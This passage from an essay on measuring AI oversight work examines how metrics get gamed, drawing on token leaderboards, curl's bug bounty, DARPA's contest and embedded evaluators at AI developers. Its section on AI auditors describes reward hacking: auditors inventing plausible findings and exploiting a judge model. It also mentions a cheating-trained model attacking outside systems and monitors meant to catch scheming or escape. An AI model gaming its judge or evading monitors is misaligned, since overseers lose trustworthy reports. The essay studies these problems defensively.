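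The result depends on the unmeasured task being essential. If the value were the sum of the hours, the bonus would raise it from 40 to 50. A red-teamer who enjoys looking for new failures also wouldn't abandon that work completely. More generally, rewards for one task should be weaker when competing tasks are harder to measure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest separating the tasks, so that one person does the measurable work for strong rewards and another does the rest for a salary. An oversight program could pay an outside firm per confirmed jailbreak and have its own staff look for unfamiliar failures. But the firm would have little reason to pass on a hunch.

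Some evidence from business fits the theory. Electronics companies were more likely to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. But this doesn't show that a red team organized this way would find more problems.

### Token targets

In 2026, staff at several technology companies competed on how much AI they used. None of the reported cases involved oversight work, but they show what happens when token use becomes a target.

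An employee at Meta, which has more than 85,000 staff, built a token-use leaderboard called "Claudeonomics". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that usage passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that some staff ran agents for hours to raise their totals. The top user averaged 281 billion tokens, which could have cost $1.4 million. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the news broke.

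Amazon's version, KiroRank, lasted until May 29, according to the Miami Herald. Employees had been running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the ranking (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). This drove up Amazon's cloud costs, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*.

A measure can become a target even when management says it isn't one. Amazon told staff that their AI usage wouldn't count in performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching anyway. Mediaweek describes one employee who gamed the ranking after a review criticized them for using AI too little.

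There is a case for usage targets. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, thinks most people won't try a new way of working without an incentive. Meta's technology chief says his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is five to ten times as productive. But a good engineer may use many tokens because he has a lot of useful work for them. Making a colleague use as many would then be an example of causal failure.

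Some companies now limit spending instead. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped employees at $1,500 a month, according to *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026). A cap limits waste but can also stop a productive search, as it would have with GPT-6 Sol in the Windows experiment.

An oversight team with a token target could meet it, and look diligent in the records, by having its monitor score every action five times or by rerunning audits it had already finished. A manager can guard against this by reporting tokens next to the confirmed issues from the same work, and by reading a random sample of runs to see what each was for. Reading the sample takes some reviewer time, and a month of careful searching that finds nothing will look bad when its tokens are shown next to zero confirmed issues. None of the leaderboard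 cases tested this pairing.

Rogelberg also quotes Scott Wu, who runs the AI coding company Cognition, as saying companies should rank engineers by output instead of tokens. Bug bounties have rewarded output for years, and they have their own problems.

### Counts of findings

A bug bounty normally pays only for reports that the recipient accepts, which might seem to rule out rewards for invented ones. But a finder gains from submitting any report for which:

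chance of acceptance × reward > cost of writing the report

If an accepted report earns $1,000 and takes a day's work worth $400, the finder needs a 40% chance of acceptance to break even. If an AI model writes the report for $1, a 0.1% chance is enough. At that rate, the recipient pays to check about 999 rejected reports for each one it accepts.

Reports to curl show roughly this pattern. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI slop. The project ended its bounty at the end of January 2026, explaining that bounties give people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems (quoted in TechRadar, *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*). *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) and his later posts describe what happened next.

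| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025, with a bounty | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026, without a bounty | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| July 2026, with reporting closed | 1, by private email | Not assessed |
| First week of August 2026 | 7 | 1 |

The confirmation rate tripled, but ending the bounty may not be the main reason. AI tools were improving at the same time, and people from more than 20 other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. On the other hand, the bounty platform Bugcrowd saw submissions more than quadruple during three weeks of March, most of them false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Curl's reports were getting better that month. This suggests that money does attract bad reports, although curl and Bugcrowd differ in many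 other ways.

The higher confirmation rate also didn't reduce the work. Of every 100 reports curl received in 2025, about 95 were not vulnerabilities. Twice as many reports at a 15% confirmation rate would include about 170 that were not. Many of those describe real bugs, but someone still has to read them. Stenberg, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that by May the project was receiving more than one report a day.

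LWN reports that curl tried several deterrents before ending its bounty. It used a form to ask reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. It also banned reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree.

Bugcrowd argues that a platform first has to know who is submitting reports, because limits on anonymous accounts don't work. It restricts how many reports new researchers can send and favors faster handling for people with a good record. The company says such measures "seem to make a dent" but gives no figures, and it has a service to sell. These measures disadvantage newcomers, whose first report may be serious and correct.

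A refundable deposit would discourage reports that are unlikely to be accepted. If the finder in the $1 example lost a $100 deposit for each rejected report, only reports with at least a 9% chance of acceptance would be worth submitting. A deposit would also deter honest people who are short of money or unsure of their finding. This deterrent matters more for reports about AI behavior, because a reviewer might reject a real failure that appears in only one run out of 50.

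Penalties for false reports don't reduce the number of true but trivial ones. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg complains that AI models try strange combinations of curl's options that nobody is likely to use, then report any odd result as a vulnerability. He considers the number of combinations almost infinite, so a finder could keep adding to the count without making users safer. Anyone searching for jailbreaks could do the same with an endless supply of contrived prompts.

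Curl's higher bar for low-severity vulnerabilities filters out some of these reports, but a finder can appeal, and another body in the public cataloguing system can then recognize a vulnerability that curl refused.

### Confirmed issues, fix rates and incidents

Counting only confirmed issues removes most of the reward for reporting nonsense, but finders can still choose easy targets, such as the disk-image code in the Windows experiment. A program can prevent this by deciding in advance which areas to search, though it will then spend more per issue because some areas will be hard.

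Finders can also benefit from a lenient confirmer. A supplier paid per confirmed issue wants lenient verdicts, while a developer about to release a model wants strict ones. Separating finders from confirmers helps only if the confirmer gains nothing from either verdict, so an outside firm that depends on the supplier for its next contract is not independent.

Random rechecks are a fairly cheap safeguard. If 10% of a large set of confirmed issues are false, 30 random rechecks will include at least one of them 96% of the time. At the $200 per finding assumed earlier, that costs $6,000. The second reviewer mustn't know the first verdict, and the sample should include rejected findings too, so that the rechecks can also catch real issues that were wrongly rejected.

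Curl now lets anyone recheck its assessments of low- and medium-severity flaws. Since October 26, 2026, it has asked people to report these flaws in its public issue tracker, where outsiders can comment on each assessment or dispute it. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg hopes outside comments will help the project "stay honest," though the main reason for the change was overload. Attackers can also read public reports before a fix is released, so curl still handles serious flaws in private. The policy is too new to show whether outsiders will correct many assessments.

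A program can raise its fix rate by searching less. Program A fixed 20 of its 100 confirmed issues. If it had never run the scanner that found 60 of the other 80, its fix rate would be 50% instead of 20%, with the same number of repairs. Sistany lists several ways to get this effect, including narrowing a scan, retiring a tool and demanding more confidence before recording a finding.

If the company declares its scope, as he recommends, readers can see whether a sudden improvement coincides with a narrower search. He advises auditors to examine that record first, but admits that a company can still manufacture a good rate if nobody requires it to declare the scope. For AI models, a full public declaration could help a developer train its model specifically to pass the test, so the auditor may need to see details that the public doesn't.

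Incident counts fall when reporting becomes harder. Curl's maintainers closed their reporting channel for all of July 2026 to rest. Stenberg (2026) writes in *What the bliss taught us* that he received one report at his private address and ignored it. A chart of incoming reports would make it look as if the problem had almost vanished that month.

Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, records that the maintainers expected a flood of reports when they reopened, but only seven arrived in the first week. Some finders may have lost interest or gone elsewhere, but the flaws remained. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that the October release would fix 22 flaws, most of which had presumably been in the code in July.

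An AI developer could get the same drop in reported incidents by making staff fill in a long form for each one, or by treating people who report them as troublemakers. The developer should publish any changes to its reporting channels alongside the count. It can also compare staff reports with its monitor's alerts, which don't depend on staff being willing to report. Staging a harmless incident would test whether anybody reports it, but staff may resent the exercise if they find out afterwards.

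### AI auditors that learn to please their judge

An AI auditor can game a measure without anyone intending it to. Developers train many models by rewarding results, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward. If the reward is for findings, the auditor can learn to invent plausible ones, since that takes less work than discovering real ones. If a judge model has to confirm each finding first, the auditor can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

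Suppose an auditor submits 50 real findings and 950 false ones. The judge accepts 90% of the real findings and 2% of the false ones, so it confirms 45 real and 19 false, and 70% of the confirmed findings are real. Training rewards the auditor for all 64. If the auditor learns to write false findings that resemble those 19, the judge might come to accept 20% of the false ones. The number of confirmed findings would then nearly quadruple to 235, but only 19% of them would be real.

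*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured a milder version of this problem in 2022. As researchers optimized a model harder for a learned judge's score, that score kept rising while a more trusted score eventually fell. The researchers thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate the judge, and warned that the results might not hold for models that could. Today's models are far more capable. After Anthropic deliberately trained one on environments that rewarded cheating, the model attacked outside systems in simulations, so the effects of a bad reward can spread well beyond the original task.

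One defense is to test the judge by mixing fabricated findings with real ones. Kwon did this with an AI judge of code reviews, using fabrications about as difficult as the reviewers' own claims. The judge rejected all 12 fabrications, accepted 11 of the 12 real claims, and did not reject the other. With so few fabrications, the share it catches could still be as low as 75%. Also, nobody had trained a reviewer to fool this judge. A program that keeps training its auditor would need to repeat the test with the kind of false findings the auditor currently produces.

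A second judge that plays no part in training can provide the published figures. If the training judge's acceptance rate rises and the second judge's doesn't, the auditor has probably learned to exploit the training judge's mistakes. Model judges cost little to run, but two from the same family may share those mistakes, so people should also check a random sample. Another option is to attack the judge and retrain it, as Liang and colleagues did with the reward model in ARES.

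A test that the auditor can't influence, such as replaying each reported crash in the Windows experiment, is better still. An auditor of AI behavior could similarly supply a prompt for someone else to rerun. But an auditor can manufacture a finding by telling the model to play a villain, and the "misbehavior" will recur every time, so whoever confirms the finding has to judge the prompt as well as the answer.

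Punishing false findings too heavily encourages an auditor to raise its confirmation rate by dropping any finding that looks doubtful, including real ones. When Kwon required models from different families to agree before keeping a finding, the error rate fell, but the number of findings also fell, from eight to six. This was a single run, and Kwon treats it only as an anecdote. The remedy is to log the findings the auditor drops, check a sample of them, and pair its confirmation rate with its detection rate on planted problems.

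According to instructions Kwon quotes from one commercial code-review tool, a wrong comment wastes a few seconds, but removing a correct one loses a finding without anyone noticing. Yet the tool keeps no record of the comments it removes, so its users can't tell how often it removes correct ones.

### Scoring in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, a US defense research agency, combined several of these safeguards in a contest on software flaws. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in 2025, seven teams entered AI systems that had to find and repair flaws planted in open-source programs without human help. A test that triggered a flaw earned up to 2 points and a working patch up to 6, with more points for speed. The rules then multiplied points by an accuracy factor, where r is the share of submissions that were correct:

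1 − (1 − r)⁴

| Share of submissions correct | Share of points kept |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 10% | 34% |

This penalty is mild until most submissions are wrong. A team that doubled its correct submissions while its accuracy fell from 90% to 50% would still raise its score by almost 90%. A mild penalty seems reasonable when machines check the submissions, but it should start much earlier when an engineer has to read each one.

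The systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, according to DARPA. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. These extra finds are good evidence that the systems hadn't merely learned to recognize planted flaws. But there was no parallel contest under different rules, so nobody knows how much gaming the scoring prevented.

The design would be harder to use for AI behavior. The organizers could test a patch by running the repaired program, but a retrained model can pass the original test and then misbehave in a new situation. A similar contest for AI auditors could still reward repairs more than findings, but it would have to withhold most of the points until the repaired model passed tests that neither the auditor nor the repair team had seen.

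## Choosing a set of measures and reporting them

An oversight program can guard against many of these problems by reporting a few measures that check one another. For example, a detection rate can show that a clean record is due to poor searching, and an effort measure can show that findings fell because the program searched less. The set should be small, because people given many numbers will quote the ones they like.

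### Five steps

1. Name the decision that the numbers will inform, and write down which results would change it.
2. Choose one outcome measure that bears on that decision.
3. Pair it with an estimate of the detection rate and with one effort measure.
4. Fix the definitions before the work starts: what counts as one issue, who confirms it, when it counts as fixed, how to treat unsettled findings, and the date of the count.
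5. Name who will verify the numbers, who pays them and what they may publish.

A developer that chooses a release threshold after seeing the results can usually find one that the model meets. Writing down the threshold in advance prevents this and also shows how large a test the program needs. Suppose a developer will release a model only if the program catches at least 80% of planted problems. With 50 planted problems, the program has to catch at least 46 for the lower end of the Wilson interval to exceed 80%.

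The detection rate matters most when the outcome measure is the number of open issues, because a program can keep that number low by finding few problems. Program B has 30 open issues. A hypothetical Program C found 20 issues and fixed 15, leaving five open. If B catches 60% of planted problems and C catches 10%, B's system has about 90 real problems left and C's has about 185.

A two-person team may not have time to plant 50 problems, but planting ten is still worthwhile, even though the result will be rough. If the team catches six of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 31% to 83%, which at least rules out a search that misses nearly everything.

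A program sometimes has to change a definition partway through, as curl did when it raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities. The program can then report one period under both definitions, so readers can see how much of the change in the numbers comes from the new definition.

### Measures for the four uses

| Use | Outcome measure | Detection estimate | Effort measure | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
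| Managing a team | Confirmed issues that no other check found | A small seeded test each month | Reviewer hours | A colleague who rechecks a random sample |
| Comparing suppliers | Confirmed issues at each severity level | The same planted problems for every supplier | Total cost, including the customer's checking | The customer, or a firm it pays |
| Deciding on a release | Open issues at each severity level | A seeded test on the version awaiting release | Areas searched, with the hours spent on each | Someone who doesn't answer to the release team |
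| Assuring the public | Fixed issues and the fix rate | Share of planted attacks that lead to action | Monitoring coverage | An outside evaluator who is free to publish |

Suppliers need to search the same version of the same system. Otherwise, a mediocre supplier that happens to get the worst system will look like the best supplier. The customer should plant the problems itself and use new ones each time, since suppliers can prepare for problems they have seen before.

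One report can serve several of these uses if it includes enough of the underlying counts. A team's manager might look at the confirmation rate every week, while the person approving a release looks first at the open issues. The people running the program should still decide in advance which number they will use to make each decision.

### A sample report

This invented report extends the Program B example. The developer wants to know whether its coding agent can work without a person approving each command.

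| Entry | Program B, third quarter |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to let the agent run commands without approval |
| Scope | Version 4, on coding tasks of up to eight hours; no tests of chat or web browsing |
| Definition of one issue | One behavior with one trigger in this version |
| Effort | 2,000 runs, with $60,000 spent on tokens; 240 hours of checking, at a cost of $24,000 |
| Failed runs | 1,870 runs that found nothing, at a cost of $54,000 in tokens |
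| Findings | 150 candidates, or 120 after merging duplicates |
| Verdicts | 90 confirmed, 24 rejected and 6 unsettled; confirmation rate 75% |
| Fixed issues | 60 (67%), each with no failures in 300 reruns |
| Fix rate by severity | Critical 4 of 6, high 12 of 24, medium 28 of 40, low 16 of 20 |
| Open issues | 30: 2 critical, 12 high, 12 medium and 4 low; mitigations in place for 8 |
| Detection rate | 30 of 50 planted problems, or 60% (95% interval: 46% to 72%) |
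| Estimated problems remaining | 90 (range: 65 to 135), of which 30 are known |
| Known misses | 7 real problems that users reported after last quarter's audit |
| Cost | $933 per confirmed issue and $1,400 per fixed issue, excluding setup, repairs and the seeded test |
| Verification | Engineers outside the audit team ruled on every finding; an outside firm on a fixed fee rechecked 30 at random and overturned one, which the counts reflect |
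| Changes since last quarter | None in scope or definitions |

Someone could truthfully write in a press release that the program fixed 60 issues, two thirds of those confirmed, even if there were about 150 real problems and the program removed only about 40% of them.

The severity entries matter most to the decision. Engineers fixed 80% of low-severity issues but only half of high-severity ones. Two critical issues are still open, which is a good reason to keep requiring approval for now. Fixing those two may not be enough. The search found six critical issues, and if it finds them at the same 60% rate as other issues, there are about ten in total and about four are still undiscovered.

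If the report left out the failed runs, the token cost of a confirmed issue would appear to be $67 instead of $667. A manager who budgeted $67 per issue would run out of money after a tenth of the work.

The developer could publish nearly all of this without helping an attacker, because the table includes the number of open issues but no descriptions of them. The scope entry is the most likely to cause an argument, since customers would learn from it that nobody tested the agent's web browsing.

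### What the published proposals count

Several groups have proposed what developers and auditors should report. Each proposal covers part of this list.

Pesoli and colleagues recommend that reports on AI-led searches for software flaws include at least 16 fields. The fields track findings from raw candidates to patches, along with the hours and money spent. The time to the first useful finding and the engineering work on the tools around the model are uncommon elsewhere. The first distinguishes discovering a flaw from rediscovering it after someone has pointed the model at the right code. The second matters because tools built for one kind of flaw can make a model look better at searching in general than it is. None of the fields is an estimate of what the search missed.

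*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, GovAI, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies that use AI to do AI research. It is partly about the "oversight gap," the difference between how much oversight this research needs and how much it gets. One metric is the share of deliberate sabotage attempts that a company's oversight catches in a controlled experiment (a seeded test). Another is the share of AI-generated work, such as code or data analysis, that turns out to have defects, broken down by how much review it had received.

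The defect metric also records whether people found each defect during review, after review or after the work was in use. A company can use this record to estimate what share of defects its reviewers catch, without having to plant defects as a test. If reviewers find 40 defects in a batch of code and people find another 10 later, the reviewers caught at most 80%, and less if some defects were never found.

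Chan and colleagues also rate how hard each metric would be to collect. For tracking oversight, the easiest starting points are surveys about AI's role in major decisions, records of how researchers spend their time, and lists of what AI systems may do without approval. The defect metric takes the most work, and it is moderately to highly sensitive because it could expose poor oversight. A company that starts with the easiest metrics and publishes the least sensitive ones will therefore report a lot about its oversight activities and little about whether they work. The paper suggests that companies could share some sensitive metrics only with auditors or governments.

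Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that their developers didn't intend), starts from claims instead of counts. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, list six claims about monitoring that independent evaluators could test from inside a developer. Three of them correspond closely to measures in the sample report or the table of uses:

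- Monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its agents internally. This is monitoring coverage.
- If a model started running inside the company outside its developers' control, the monitors would detect it. This is a detection rate.
- The monitors themselves are trustworthy. This concerns the verifier, since developers often build monitors from their own models.

METR has published its own proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk of losing control of AI. Its planned work at OpenAI shows more concretely what an evaluator might examine. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR will set its own priorities and can sample saved versions of the model, records of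 its behavior and the monitoring logs.

| Proposal | What it counts | Who checks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesoli and colleagues | Findings from candidate to patch, with hours and costs | The people who maintain the software | What the search missed |
| Chan and colleagues | Sabotage caught, defects, incidents and time spent on oversight | Mostly the company itself | How many defects the company then fixed |
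| monika_j and Hobbhahn | Whether six claims about monitoring hold | Evaluators inside the developer | Sandboxes and other ways to contain an agent |
| METR's plan for OpenAI | Misbehavior in one training run, including what other tests missed | METR, within the access agreed | OpenAI's other training runs |

A developer could combine these approaches with little conflict. It could use the fields from Pesoli and colleagues to describe the search, and the sabotage experiments from Chan and colleagues to estimate what the search missed. Evaluators inside the company would then check both.

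### Whether verification is premature

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks people are too quick to try to verify claims. She argues that a claim must first be precise enough for evidence to disprove it. AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague for that, and no company's claims cover all the important questions.

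The science is also at an early stage, with no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark. In that case, an auditor who confirmed the score would learn little about the risk.

Cotra would rather have outside evaluators produce new evidence as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about risk and finding ways to test them, and then publish as much of it as possible so that readers can disagree with their conclusions. Publishing would also let competitors copy methods that work, let scientists with no stake in AI companies join the debate about standards, and let everyone see which evaluators do good work. She admits that this has limits. METR described its methods in the Hugging Face inquiry but did not share its prompts or code.

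METR's record supports her view that evaluators can learn a lot without a precise claim to check. METR's *Updates* describes a March 2026 exercise in which one employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported similar results from a three-week exercise at OpenAI.

One answer to Cotra is that asking for claims can make companies more precise. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims and report the results publicly. The evaluator would then set the questions a developer has to address, which could prevent the developer from choosing only easy ones.

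But some of the proposed claims are still too vague to test. For example, "Monitors would detect it" leaves out how often, how quickly and for what kinds of attempt. A testable version might be that monitors flag at least 80% of 50 staged attempts within an hour. An evaluator could check that, but the result would apply only to attempts like the staged ones.

Claims that something never happened are even harder to confirm. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) aims for developers to be able to say that a model never attempted to subvert them during internal use. One recorded attempt would disprove this claim. A clean record is weaker evidence, and how much it supports the claim depends on the monitor's detection rate. A monitor that catches half of all attempts would miss three independent attempts in a row 12.5% of the time.

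A second answer to Cotra's objection is that many useful claims don't depend on unsettled science. An evaluator can already check how many agent actions a monitor read, rerun the tests on 30 fixed issues, or count how many planted attacks reached a human reviewer. The objection is strong against verifying that a model is safe, but much weaker against verifying these results.

Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle to Cotra's alternative. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic would rather give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgment on whatever stays private, which Cotra wants to avoid.

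The main tradeoff between the two approaches is in how evaluators spend their time. Checking counts is fairly routine, and an ordinary audit firm could probably learn to do much of it. Few people can investigate how a frontier model behaves, and their time would be better spent on questions that nobody yet knows how to answer with a count.

### Who verifies, and on what terms

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need this access because testing only the finished model is too late. The problems behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, and outsiders can't check these procedures by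 questioning the model.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both started such arrangements, on different terms. In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team of six from METR access to its internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. It can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

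In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that they give evaluators less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a month. If the logs no longer exist and OpenAI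 declines to attest, Apollo can't report the gap, but it can say that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how that limits its conclusions.

That right to describe the limits matters a lot. A company that can secretly redact evidence has something close to a veto, because it can leave a conclusion in place but remove all the evidence for it. Readers who know that evidence is missing can at least treat the conclusion with more caution.

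Four months is also a short time for a system that changes constantly. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. A quarterly report would suit the measures in the sample, because fixes take time and a new model can make an old detection rate obsolete.

### Who pays

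Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Under pooled funding, several developers would pay into a common fund and someone else would choose the evaluator, so no company could punish a harsh report by switching evaluators.

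METR, by contrast, depends on AI companies more for access than for money. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably have bought the $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied for the Hugging Face inquiry. But it can't buy access to unreleased models and internal records, which a company can refuse to provide.

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

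These are fair criticisms of relying on METR alone, especially as a substitute for a regulator, but they are weaker reasons to keep METR out. Few people understand frontier models well enough to investigate them, and many of them know each other. Applying an accountant's rules today could exclude most of the competent evaluators and leave the job to firms that are independent but easily misled.

If a second evaluator can rerun the seeded test, the first evaluator's friendships matter less. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, makes a similar point in the EconoTimes article, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatability helps less with judgments about which risks to investigate, because a friendly evaluator can do harm by not looking.

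### Legal requirements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Developers must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but they don't have to hire any. The law also sets no common definition of a confirmed or fixed issue, so two developers could both comply and still publish figures that can't be compared.

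SB 813, California's bill on certifying independent testers, could address some of Gyges's concerns if the state set rules on conflicts of interest. The state or the certified organizations would also have to agree on definitions to make the results comparable.

Financial auditing shows that requiring standard measures can be difficult even in an established profession. In November 2024, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US regulator of firms that audit listed companies, adopted a rule requiring many of those firms to report eight kinds of metrics. Seven covered the auditors and their work, such as workload, experience, training, staff retention and how they divided their hours. Only one covered results, by tracking how often companies had to restate accounts the firm had audited. The board withdrew the rule in February 2025, before the Securities and Exchange Commission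 had decided whether to approve it.

The seven metrics on staffing and hours have the same weakness as tokens and review hours, since an experienced team with a light workload can still miss a fraud. But a restatement often reveals an error that the auditor missed. AI evaluators could similarly publish the number of serious problems found in each system after they assessed it. This number would arrive late and omit problems that nobody noticed, but an evaluator couldn't improve it just by working longer hours or writing more reports.
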